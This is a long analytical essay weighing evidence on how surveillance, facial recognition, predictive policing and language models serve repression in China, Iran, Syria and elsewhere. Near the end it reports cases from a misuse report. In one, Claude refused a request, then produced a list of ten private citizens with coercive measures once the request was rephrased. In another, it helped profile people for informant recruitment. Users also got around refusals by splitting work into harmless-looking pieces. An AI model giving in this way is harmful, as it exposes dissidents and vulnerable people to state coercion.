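When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Simply comparing unrest with purchases could therefore make the technology seem not to reduce unrest, or even to increase it.

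Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When protests break out in several parts of China on the same day, a thunderstorm may keep people indoors in one city while another has clear skies. Part of the difference in unrest between the two cities is then due to the weather, which has nothing to do with what their police have bought. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then compared how much unrest weather favorable to protest produced in prefectures whose police had bought more or less facial recognition.

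A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition reduced the effect of favorable weather by about a quarter, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local government. Prefectures with more past unrest did not respond differently to the weather either.

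In average weather, one standard deviation more facial recognition went with about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, against an average of 2.4. With all the controls included, the difference shrank to about 0.04 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the finding above does not mean that facial recognition cut unrest by a quarter. The technology mostly seems to have made unrest less severe when conditions favored unrest. That may be what a ruler most wants, because in Granovetter's and Kuran's theories a protest becomes dangerous when it grows large enough to draw in others.

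Cameras alone did not reduce the effect of favorable weather on unrest, but cameras and facial recognition together reduced it by more than half. However, prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, probably because police buy this equipment where they face trouble. Because the weather varies by chance but the amount of equipment does not, the method only partly solves the problem of comparing calm and restless places.

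News reports may also be a poor measure of unrest. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as of a boycott. A city that buys facial recognition might also become better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, that Radio Free Asia's reports gave similar totals, and that protests, demands and threats, which censors may treat differently, all showed the same pattern. These are good reasons to trust the overall count, but weaker evidence that reporting did not change in the particular places that bought the technology.

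The purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied were of facial recognition software, so the gain they found came from identifying people, not from forecasting their behavior. They call AI a "technology of prediction", but they use the term broadly, to cover both matching a name to a face and forecasting who will join a protest. They list both among the ways AI could help a ruler. In their account, police use facial recognition to identify new faces at a protest, to track people they already suspect, or to discourage people from taking part.

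Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. The Stasi needed people to listen and watch for thousands of hours in a case like Reiner Kunze's. Chinese police seem to have used software to save some of this kind of labor.

### What cameras do without facial recognition

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer comparison of Chinese cities presented at a conference in August 2026, uses much more protest data. It combines records of 136,330 protests with 8.2 million street-level photographs, in which software counted the surveillance cameras. Cities whose governments had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests.

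Cameras affected where people protested. In the most heavily monitored places, there were fewer protests within 200 meters of the cameras and possibly a few more between 200 and 400 meters away, so protesters may simply have moved a short distance.

This pattern matches the one in *AI-tocracy*, and the newer work counts protests rather than statements in the news. But a link between purchases and protests across cities is weaker evidence of causation than the comparison using weather, because cities that could afford facial recognition may also have had more police or settled disputes over wages and land faster.

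The paper argues that facial recognition lets police identify people from traces of their behavior and stop organizers before a protest grows. This may only require recognizing a person who has already begun to organize, not predicting who will. The Guatemalan police also acted on preparations already under way, using human agents and paper files.

These results may explain why Xu found more arrests in counties with cameras. Police can use camera footage as evidence after a protest, so arrests can rise even if the number of protests stays the same. People who expect to be recognized also have more reason to stay away from protests.

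Cameras may also make a government more popular. *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, by Feng, Ma and colleagues, studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. It used the number of camera manufacturers a city already had as an instrumental variable, since a city with local manufacturers was likely to install more cameras. Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime that happens in public view. Residents of these cities felt safer, worked longer hours and were more satisfied with the government. If the satisfaction is real, surveillance could reduce dissent without identifying dissidents. But people who know that the state is watching may be more careful in how they answer surveys.

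### Internet access and killing in Syria

An open internet connection helps a government's opponents organize, but it also lets the government read their messages and identify them. A shutdown makes both harder. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) examined this trade-off during the Syrian civil war, when the government sometimes cut off the internet and sometimes left it running.

Gohdes used software to sort records of killings by whether they targeted particular people. Areas with more internet access saw more targeted killing, while areas with little access saw more indiscriminate violence. This pattern is consistent with the government using online surveillance to choose its victims. A CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book describes a similar expectation for governments generally, that surveillance supports targeted violence and that internet shutdowns tend to accompany mass repression.

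The main difficulty is that the government did not choose at random where to leave the internet on. An army that has soldiers and informants in a town can arrest and kill particular people there without reading their messages, and it may bomb a town that it cannot enter. Shelling can also destroy phone lines, so internet access could partly reflect who held the territory. Gohdes expected online surveillance to matter most in areas that the government did not fully control, where it had fewer other sources of information. If so, online surveillance replaced some of the information that informants would have given the police.

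Surveillance helped the Syrian government by letting it find people. Messages and contacts may have revealed plans, but the evidence concerns whom the government killed, not how well it could predict what anyone would do next. The evidence also comes from a civil war, where a government may care little about killing the wrong person. Police in a stable dictatorship might use the same messages very differently.

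### Digital repression and the survival of dictatorships

Gohdes's findings make it harder to interpret comparisons between countries. Monitoring is only one of the six practices in the index that Frantz and colleagues used. The others are censorship, filtering, two kinds of shutdown, and state-controlled social media platforms. If Gohdes is right, monitoring gives police information about individuals while shutdowns cut it off, yet both raise a country's score. Countries that do one usually do the others, so their effects would be hard to separate statistically.

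A government can get a high score with crude methods. Eritrea and Tajikistan scored higher than their technical abilities would suggest, probably because shutting down the internet takes little skill. Tunisia's dictatorship had the third-highest average score, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters overthrew it in 2011.

Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships with more digital repression lasted longer, but this does not show that the repression kept them in power. A secure government has more time and money to build such systems, and a collapsing one may lose the ability to run them. The finding also rests on only 41 collapses in 17 years. When the researchers compared each regime with itself over time, they found almost no effect. That comparison is better evidence about cause because it controls for lasting differences between countries, such as a loyal army or a rich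 economy. But digital repression changes slowly, and 17 years may be too short to detect a modest effect.

The link between digital repression and less protest is better supported, because it appeared within regimes as their own digital repression increased. The effect on whether a country had any protest in a given year weakened over time, while the effect on the number of protests grew from about 6 to 10 percent. Digital repression may have become worse at preventing the first protest of a year but better at stopping others from following it. This would fit the Chinese evidence that facial recognition matters most when unrest is likely to spread, although the index does not measure facial recognition.

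### Why Xu and Steinert can both be right

Xu found that better surveillance was associated with more political prisoners, while Steinert found fewer prisoners in East German counties with more informants. Both findings can be true if the effect of information varies from place to place.

The two governments started from very different levels of repression. Chinese counties average about 500,000 residents, so 0.13 recorded prisoners per county a year is about one for every four million people. East Germany imprisoned roughly 30 to 37 people per 100,000 each year for political reasons, more than a thousand times the Chinese rate. The figures are not fully comparable, since the East German one covers the harsh 1950s and includes people caught trying to leave the country. But even if human rights groups had recorded only one in a hundred Chinese cases, the East German rate would still be more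 than ten times higher.

China's low rate suggests that its ruler is cautious, and East Germany's high rate suggests that its ruler was ruthless. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, better information led the cautious ruler to jail more people and the ruthless ruler to jail fewer. Xu cites Dimitrov and Sassoon's finding that communist Bulgaria's secret police switched from mass repression to surveillance and targeted repression once they could collect more detailed information about citizens.

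Xu's results allow a rough test of this explanation. If it is right, surveillance should add fewer arrests in Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where police arrest far more activists than elsewhere, so excluding those regions should increase the estimated effect. Excluding them raised the difference-in-differences estimate from 0.095 to 0.109 prisoners but halved the other method's estimate, from 0.084 to 0.042. The results therefore neither support nor rule out the explanation.

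The two studies also differ in timing. Xu measured effects in the first years after a new system arrived, while Steinert mostly compared counties that had long had different numbers of informants. The same improvement in information could therefore produce both results.

Suppose a county has 100 hidden opponents of the government. Each year the police find and jail 5 percent of them, five more people become opponents, and nobody who has been jailed goes back to opposing the government. Arrests stay at five a year and the number of opponents at large stays at 100. If a new system lets the police find and jail 20 percent of opponents each year, arrests jump to 20 in the first year, fall to about 11 in the fifth and 7 in the tenth, and eventually return to five, with only about 25 opponents still at large. If surveillance also frightens some people out of opposition, so that only three new opponents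 appear each year, arrests eventually fall to three, below the original five.

Someone studying the first few years would find more arrests, as Xu did, while someone comparing this county with a less closely watched one decades later could find fewer, as Steinert did. The gap Xu found had disappeared by 2017, which fits this account but could also mean that people had learned to hide or that other counties had caught up.

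Steinert had Stasi records of covert harassment as well as of prisoners, but Xu's database does not include people whose employers quietly received a police warning. If Chinese police used more covert methods as their information improved, the number of prisoners would understate the increase in repression.

Xu's and Steinert's results could differ simply because one of them is wrong, and neither is certain enough to rule that out. Lichter and colleagues found a slightly positive relationship between arrests and informants in East Germany, which is closer to Xu's result than to Steinert's. Xu's estimate amounts to one additional recorded prisoner per county about every ten years, and it depends on what outside groups managed to learn.

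Using arrest counts to measure what prediction adds would have the same difficulty. In the example, the county arrests five people a year both before the new system is introduced and long after, although the number of opponents at large has fallen by three quarters.

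## Predictive systems that security services have built

Leaked police files sometimes reveal whom a predictive system picked out and why, while arrest counts can't show what the system contributed. The fullest files come from Xinjiang, the region of northwestern China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group, announced that it had a government contract to gather data on citizens' everyday behavior and predict terrorism. The result was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP).

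### One week in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the platform drew on cameras, checkpoints, devices that log nearby phones, electricity use and package deliveries. Officials also went door to door, entering details such as people's height and the color of their cars into an app. When the platform detected something irregular, it sent the police instructions to investigate.

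In seven days in June 2017, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons", according to a police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Police sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706. The bulletin gives mostly practical reasons for not detaining the others. Police couldn't find some of them, and others had died but someone else was still using their identity cards. Some students and government officials were "difficult to handle".

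The Stasi cleared seven of every eight people whose preliminary checks it closed in 1988. In Xinjiang, police locked up two thirds of the people on the list. At that pace they would have interned about 816,000 people in a year, which fits estimates, cited by Human Rights Watch, that the camps held up to a million.

These figures don't measure how many of the 15,683 were dangerous, because nobody can observe what interned people would have done if they had stayed free. The scale of the internment also makes it hard to credit the list with much, since a government that interns one in 13 members of a group at random will catch about 8 percent of its hidden opponents. The platform may have done better, but no published evidence shows by how much.

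### The rules behind the names

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officials' app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Much of the system seemed to follow simple if-then rules. The app prompted officers to investigate people for things such as driving a car or using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal, or leaving their home area without police permission. It also flagged 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

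Human Rights Watch had no access to the central system, so it could not rule out more advanced analysis there. James Mulvenon, an intelligence specialist whom ICIJ interviewed, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that uses machine learning to anticipate who will act against the state. He may have been describing what its builders wanted, since the reasons officials recorded for detaining people look much more like the simple rules.

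In *China* (2020), Human Rights Watch analyzed a leaked spreadsheet that gave a sentence or two on why officials had sent each of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture to a camp. Officials had listed one woman for receiving four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. They had listed a man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s, and others for repeatedly switching off their phones, so a precaution against surveillance was grounds for suspicion. For some detainees, officials gave little more than the person's age, describing people born after 1980 as untrustworthy.

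Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of the people on the list, but only about a fifth of those people had allegedly downloaded or shared forbidden material themselves. The rest were related to someone who had, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The list contained no accusation that any of them had committed or planned violence.

The police also searched phones for copies of about 50,000 files that they considered violent or terrorist. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023), they searched 1.2 million phones in Urumqi, the regional capital, nearly 11 million times over nine months. They found matches on about 1,400, or one phone in 860.

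| Material on the matched phones | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or gruesome | 42% | 590 |
| Common Islamic religious material | 12% | 170 |
| Openly political | 6% | 85 |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 55 |
| Impossible to identify | 48% | 670 |

Human Rights Watch emphasizes that 57 percent of the matched files were ordinary religious material. When phones are counted instead of files, that share is much lower, and violent material was the most common kind the organization could identify. But the violent category includes videos of drug cartels, and watching one is weak evidence that a person will attack somebody. Only about one in 21,000 of the phones searched is known to have held a call for violence.

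The platform mostly did the first of the four tasks, finding people. It found those who had called abroad, prayed, traveled or owned a certain file, and the police treated each of these acts as a predictor of disloyalty. The closest thing to psychology in the Aksu list is the occasional remark that someone had "unstable thoughts". Nothing in these files suggests that officers needed to know what a particular person feared or wanted, since nearly everybody they acted against got the same treatment.

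The platform also needed a great deal of labor. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims. The app scored these officials on how many tasks they completed. One of them told Human Rights Watch that when local offices received arrest quotas, officers began detaining people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbors. Later, tired officials faked the checks. When the system lost track of a villager, they asked him whether he had been working in his fields and, as soon as he said yes, recorded that everything was fine. The quotas inflated the number of suspects and the faked checks later hid some, which is the kind of distortion Anastasopoulos and Lian predict.

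The data may have made the most difference to people the police did not send to the camps. Checkpoints let some residents travel freely, kept others in their home district and barred others from public places. Human Rights Watch argues that this gave the authorities something close to Mao-era control over movement while still letting workers go where the economy needed them. The added control came from identifying people at checkpoints and enforcing restrictions on them, so it would have worked just as well if the police had chosen badly whom to restrict.

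### Lists of key individuals

Elsewhere in China, the police rely heavily on lists of people they already have a reason to watch. In Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*, Pei, a political scientist, describes two such programs. The police run the Key Population program and have to check regularly on everyone in it. The Key Individuals program covers people such as repeat petitioners. Both classify people by what they have done or what group they belong to, so listing someone is a crude forecast that they will cause trouble.

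Some lists hold more detail about each person. *China's Surveillance State Has Tens of Millions of New Targets* describes an early database on Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government has persecuted since 1999. Police could record who had introduced a person to the movement, whom the person practiced with, and how dedicated the person was. These records are part of a psychological profile, and they include the relationships that police would need to know under Granovetter's theory. Such databases later became a regular product, and police issued at least 13 tenders for databases of key individuals between October 2015 and May 2019.

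### Whether machines replace informants

In *The Sentinel State*, Pei calls China's surveillance system "above all a labor-intensive project". Using local government yearbooks, he estimates in the China Leadership Monitor that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. The top of that range matches the density that Steinert gives for East Germany, one informant for every 89 citizens. The comparison is crude because Pei's figure leaves out the more specialized informants whom the police recruit, and many ordinary informants probably report little or nothing.

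The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives Pei's estimate that China's main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. At the ratio of staff to citizens of East Germany's Stasi, it would have 8.4 million. Part of the gap exists because the Stasi's figure includes staff who guarded borders and spied abroad. China still seems to use far fewer secret police per person, partly because it concentrates on selected people and places, and partly because ordinary police, informants and technology do much of the surveillance.

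Pei concludes that technology has helped the party a great deal but has many blind spots, so people still have to do most surveillance tasks, such as confirming where a key individual is. His evidence mostly predates the newest AI, but the Xinjiang platform supports his conclusion because it created more work than officials could finish. Beraja and colleagues found evidence that points the other way: police who bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers. The two findings are compatible if machines replace people who watch streets and screens but not informants, who can report intentions that cameras cannot detect.

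### The push for predictive policing

China's government now wants the police to assess more than the people already on its watchlists. In 2024 the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, told police forces to move toward predictive policing after a series of violent street attacks. In *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times analysis, Olcott (2026) quotes Pei as saying that the old system was poor at understanding the intentions of people who were not already under watch.

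Olcott examined 12 tenders and found that police were mostly buying cameras and software that raise an alert when a crowd builds up, a car moves erratically, or someone lingers on a bridge and may be suicidal. These alerts forecast the next few minutes in one place and don't require knowing who anybody is. Officers can also type a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. This saves hours of viewing, but it helps police find people rather than predict what they will do. Olcott reports no test of whether the alerts prevent anything.

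The spending is modest. District budgets ranged from just under one million to about ten million yuan. If all of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent the highest amount, the total would be about 28 billion yuan, compared with the 300 billion that analysts estimate the first generation of cameras cost to buy and install. Some local governments pay late or cannot afford the new cameras, which cost up to three times as much as the old ones, so they replace only the servers that process the video. A person familiar with Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, expects spending to rise quickly.

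A patent from the Fujian Police Academy proposes more ambitious software that would use sound sensors, cameras and official reports to flag an incident as it begins. According to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026), the software would analyze recordings of any incident it missed in order to improve. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) reports that the aim is to detect "potential mass incidents", an official term for protests and other gatherings. The software would forecast an event from signs that it had already started, rather than predict what any particular person will do.

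In August 2025, Guizhou Normal University proposed something closer to individualized behavioral prediction, using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports on a person's "personality traits" and "long-term emotional states", according to China Media Project. Of the Chinese proposals described here, this one relies most openly on psychology. It would also depend on people to write the reports, probably most of all on teachers or social workers who knew the person, because language models did poorly at inferring personality from people's posts in tests by Di Cursi and colleagues.

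A patent or tender can show that someone thought of a system or wanted to buy one, but not that it works. ChinaFile studied some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and found that local systems were only partly coordinated and of uncertain effectiveness. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (Wang, 2025) describes a Beijing conference where companies promoted AI to visiting police officers.

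### What the Geedge and GoLaxy leaks contain

Geedge Networks tried to predict which citizens might become political threats, and its researchers wanted to use a large language model for the forecasting. The company's leaked files include minutes and progress reports from its research teams. The files are better evidence than a sales pitch because the company wrote them for its own use.

Geedge's researchers ran short of computing power. The United States had banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it also banned the slower versions that the chipmaker Nvidia had designed to comply with the first ban. In files from 2024, the researchers discussed "GPU limitations" and turned to knowledge graphs, an older kind of database that stores facts as links, such as who called whom. They also looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia A800 chips they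 already had.

Benson and Goldstein infer that export controls slowed the work, and they use the case to argue for stricter controls. The timing fits, but a knowledge graph may also have been the better tool, since an officer can check each link in it and nobody has shown that a language model can forecast dissent from such data. The files end in 2024 and do not show that Geedge ever used the predictive part. The company has supplied its monitoring and censorship products to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

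Leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that says it has worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, describe collecting social media data to profile selected users, then trying to influence them through AI personas that adapt to each one. Tailoring actions to individuals in this way is closer to the Stasi's use of profiles than anything in the Xinjiang files. The leak shows what the company offered, but it is unknown how many people, if any, its personas have persuaded.

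### Language models as analysts and recruiters

Security services can now use language models without a company like Geedge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes state-linked users in China, Iran and Mali who used its model Claude for surveillance before Anthropic banned them.

One Chinese operation wrote dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and members of Falun Gong. Its template had fields for each target's scandals and for exploitable leverage. The work had once occupied many teams of analysts, but a single office was now producing thousands of investigations a month. By comparison, the Stasi opened 7,097 preliminary checks in all of 1988, though each could involve informants and months of attention. The dossiers came largely from public sources, so the office had reduced the labor of desk research without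 necessarily learning anything private.

Language models have made it much cheaper to read people's messages. If a person sends and receives 2,000 words a day, an officer who reads 250 words a minute would need about 49 hours a year to read them all. Doing this for a million people would take about 24,000 full-time officers. A language model would process roughly a million tokens, or word fragments, per person per year, so at one dollar per million tokens it could read all their messages for about $1 million a year. The security service would then be limited by how many officers it had to act on what the model found.

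In Iran, a unit linked to the security services used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The organization behind it claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That is fewer people than the Stasi began checking in 1988, though Iran has more than five times the population East Germany had. The organization's case files had fields for a person's beliefs and social media accounts, and a tab headed "action". In Mali, a lone consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number. The system runs on local language models, so banning the consultant from Claude did not shut it down. Shortages of advanced chips may therefore limit this kind of surveillance less than they limited Geedge's research.

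In the small case that comes closest to prediction, a Chinese police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on threats to stability. Claude refused at first, but the student rephrased the request and got a document naming ten private citizens and a measure to use against each, such as close monitoring, a coercive "talk", or interception before they could petition. Using these measures would be preventive repression of people like the schoolteacher with her petition. Anthropic does not report how the student chose the ten or whether any of them had been planning anything.

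A Chinese user, probably a contractor for state security, used Claude to help recruit informants in Syria. He collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to find people with access to Uyghur fighters. Claude helped him profile those who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. He also noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, which is useful only to a state that can reach those relatives. He then spent several days trying to recruit people, although he knew no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and played an expert who criticized his approach.

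These are full psychological profiles, but the goal was to pay somebody for reports on the armed units. The operation still needed a human source, although the software replaced the translator and some of the handler's skill. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone agreed to become one. Informants like those Pei describes may therefore become easier to recruit and manage as AI improves, which would give a government more of them.

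The company can see only what happens on its own service, and these cases include only users it caught, so they don't establish how common such work is. Claude refused several of the worst requests but helped with much of the software, especially when users broke a project into harmless-looking pieces.

### Controls that provoked people

Some failures came from officials misusing a system that worked as designed. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used pandemic health codes to stop bank depositors from protesting over frozen savings. The city's own inquiry found that they had turned 1,317 people's codes red, barring them from trains and public places. Of these people, 871 were not in Zhengzhou but had scanned a copy of a local code that other depositors were sharing online.

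Zhengzhou punished five officials after a public outcry. On July 10 a large crowd of depositors gathered there anyway, and men in plain clothes beat them. The next day the authorities announced the first repayments. The red codes delayed a protest by a few weeks and gave people across China a reason to distrust a public health system.

Iran's police used cameras to enforce the law that requires women to cover their hair. They announced the campaign in April 2023, and within two months they said they had sent almost a million warnings by text message, confiscated about 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts, or about one referral for every 250 warnings. Many women went on appearing in public without a headscarf, and in December 2024 the government shelved a harsher law. When hundreds of thousands of people openly break a rule, identifying them helps only if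 the police are prepared to punish them.

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country within two weeks. The government cut off the internet on January 8, 2026, and security forces shot large numbers of demonstrators indiscriminately. The government counted more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups put the toll much higher. The shutdown also cut off the messages that government analysts had been reading, the trade-off Gohdes describes in Syria. Targeted surveillance had not prevented a national uprising, and the government still resorted to mass killing, though surveillance may still have been useful in quieter years.

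### Stopping known protesters in Moscow

Moscow's police have had more success with the narrower aim of finding people already on wanted lists. Facial recognition cameras in the city's metro compare passengers with these lists, which have included people who attended protests. In a 2023 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police have also detained people for a few hours on public holidays or days when they expected a demonstration.

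The software recognizes a face, and the prediction is a rule that any officer could write down, that somebody who protested before may do so again. The rule works tolerably well because the police don't need it to be very accurate. If the person was only going to work, the police lose an afternoon and may frighten the person. The method resembles the KGB's warnings, but it uses a camera instead of an informer.

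A list of past protesters cannot include anyone who has never protested. The KGB had a similar weakness, as only 3 percent of its prosecutions for state crimes involved people it had recently warned. Such a list would do little against a crowd like the one in Leipzig in October 1989, but Moscow's police have so far faced much smaller crowds, and keeping experienced organizers off the streets on the right day may be enough to keep them small.

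### Chicago's list of likely victims and offenders

None of these governments has published a test of its predictions, so the best evaluation of a police list of individuals comes from a democracy. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up the Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The first version gave people higher scores if they had been arrested with someone who was later murdered, or with someone who had been arrested with the victim.

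RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the Chicago list in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). In the year after the list was drawn up, 405 people were murdered in Chicago, and three of them were on it. The list therefore included 0.7 percent of the murder victims, and 0.7 percent of the people on it were murdered. In a city of about 2.7 million, that still made someone on the list roughly 47 times more likely than average to be murdered. Three deaths are too few to measure this well, and the true multiple could be from about 10 to 140.

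The model found people in unusual danger, but because murder is rare, 99 percent of them were not murdered that year. The researchers could also count the cases the list had missed, because police learn of nearly every murder, whether or not they suspected anyone beforehand. A model of dissent could not be checked this way, because no government has a comparable count of its silent opponents.

Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it and found no significant difference in how likely they were to be shot or killed. The police received little guidance on what to do with the names. Some officers may have wanted to offer help, but others seem to have treated the list as a set of suspects, since people on it were nearly three times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting.

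That gap may not mean that people on the list committed more shootings. If detectives checked the list first after a shooting, they would arrest more people from it even if both groups behaved identically. The department went on to score almost 400,000 people before it abandoned the program in 2019. Later versions of the score counted arrests, so an arrest that the list had prompted could make a person look more dangerous the next time.

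## Experiments and surveys on people who are watched or targeted

A psychological profile helps a government persuade someone only if a message tailored to that person works better than a good message written for everyone. GoLaxy's personas depend on this being true, and researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of volunteers.

### Whether fitting a message to a person helps

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person argued against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the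 debate.

GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive opponent. Compared with an ordinary debate between two people, it raised by 81 percent the odds that someone ended up closer to the opponent's view. That comparison changes both the debater and the information, so isolating the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article called that difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) acknowledges a calculation error and withdraws the claim. The corrected text estimates that the facts raised the odds by 49 percent, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

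*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, found a small benefit from personalization. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people about 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization: giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, training models on conversations labeled with nine demographic and political facts, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Together these added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one.

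Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times as much. Two techniques borrowed from psychology, moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing on the listener's experiences), did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

The two studies may not conflict, because the smaller one is too uncertain to rule out a benefit as slight as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The best evidence on the other side is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In its experiments with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT matched to a reader's psychological profile influenced people more than general ones. Personality may be more useful to a persuader than age or party, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests. If so, a police force would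 need an accurate description of each person's personality, which language models did poorly at inferring from people's posts.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalization conflicting, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies find little benefit from it over strong general prompts. The second paper also describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. This changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change whether they donated. A government usually cares about what people do, so even a real shift in attitudes may overstate what it would gain.

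### What volunteers can't show about threats and recruitment

All of these experiments tailor an action to a person, but only through persuasion, the gentlest form of tailoring. A police threat can change what someone does without changing her mind. Hackenburg's participants, unlike detainees, could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. No ethics committee would let researchers threaten people's jobs to see which threat worked best, so evidence about coercion has to come from archives and leaks.

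Coercion also uses different information. Hackenburg's models had data on a person's opinions, while a Stasi file might record an affair or a drunk-driving offense. How much these details help depends on how well a crude threat already works. If a warning about their jobs would stop 70 of 100 employed petitioners and a threat tailored to each person would stop 90, using the profiles would stop 20 more people. Threatening the job of Zhang Yuqiao, the 74-year-old petitioner, would probably have been useless, and the police would have had to know what else he cared about.

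The experiments also leave out what may be the most valuable use of a profile, deciding whom to approach. Researchers assign messages at random, but police recruiting informants can choose the people most likely to agree. If two in 100 people would agree to inform, police who need ten informants must approach about 500. A profile that tripled the rate would cut that to about 167, and the number of people who refuse and might warn others would fall from 490 to about 157. The Chinese user who sought informants in Syria chose people this way, looking for those who were short of money or separated from their families. Such targeting relies on predicting individuals' behavior, and testing it would require records of refusals as well as successes.

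In China, officials and volunteers still do much of the work of dealing with particular people. A report published by the Social Science Research Council lists separate job titles for those who watch former prisoners and protesters, manage migrant workers, or guide residents' political views. These agents can change their approach during a conversation. Residents also know that they may have to see the same agent again next week, which is not true of an anonymous chatbot.

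### Whether machines cost a government less trust than informants

Lichter and colleagues guessed that electronic surveillance would do less harm to trust between people than informants did. Xu tested this in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* with 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students imagined that their university had moved them from a new dormitory to a worse one without a refund, and that people were discussing a complaint to the Ministry of Education. Some then read that the university used informants, and others that it used digital surveillance. A control group read that the university didn't know who was taking part.

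The main results come from the 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about the surveillance.

| Students' answers | Effect of informants | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0 to 10) | 1.4 lower | 0.6 lower |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10) | 1.4 lower | No clear change |
| Willingness to complain (1 to 4) | No clear change | 0.28 lower |
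| Share of students expected to join | 18 points lower | 16 points lower |

Digital surveillance discouraged students at least as much as informants did and reduced their goodwill toward the university less. But the text about informants also reminded students of betrayal and of people trading secrets for personal gain, so some of the lost trust may have come from the way Xu described informants. Xu also notes that the students would have complained online, where friends could not easily see them, so informants might have discouraged a street protest more.

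The last row of the table is the most useful for understanding protest. Before reading about any surveillance, students expected about 44 percent of their dormitory to join. Xu's analysis suggests that surveillance discouraged them mainly by lowering this expectation, rather than by reducing their trust in each other. In Granovetter's theory, a student who will join if 40 others do may stay home because she expects only 30, even if she is no more afraid than before.

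Xu also looked for the effect outside the experiment. On August 12, 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship rose sharply. People interviewed for a national survey just after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those interviewed just before, but they trusted other people just as much. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the accident itself could also have lowered their confidence in petitions.

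### What Chinese citizens accept

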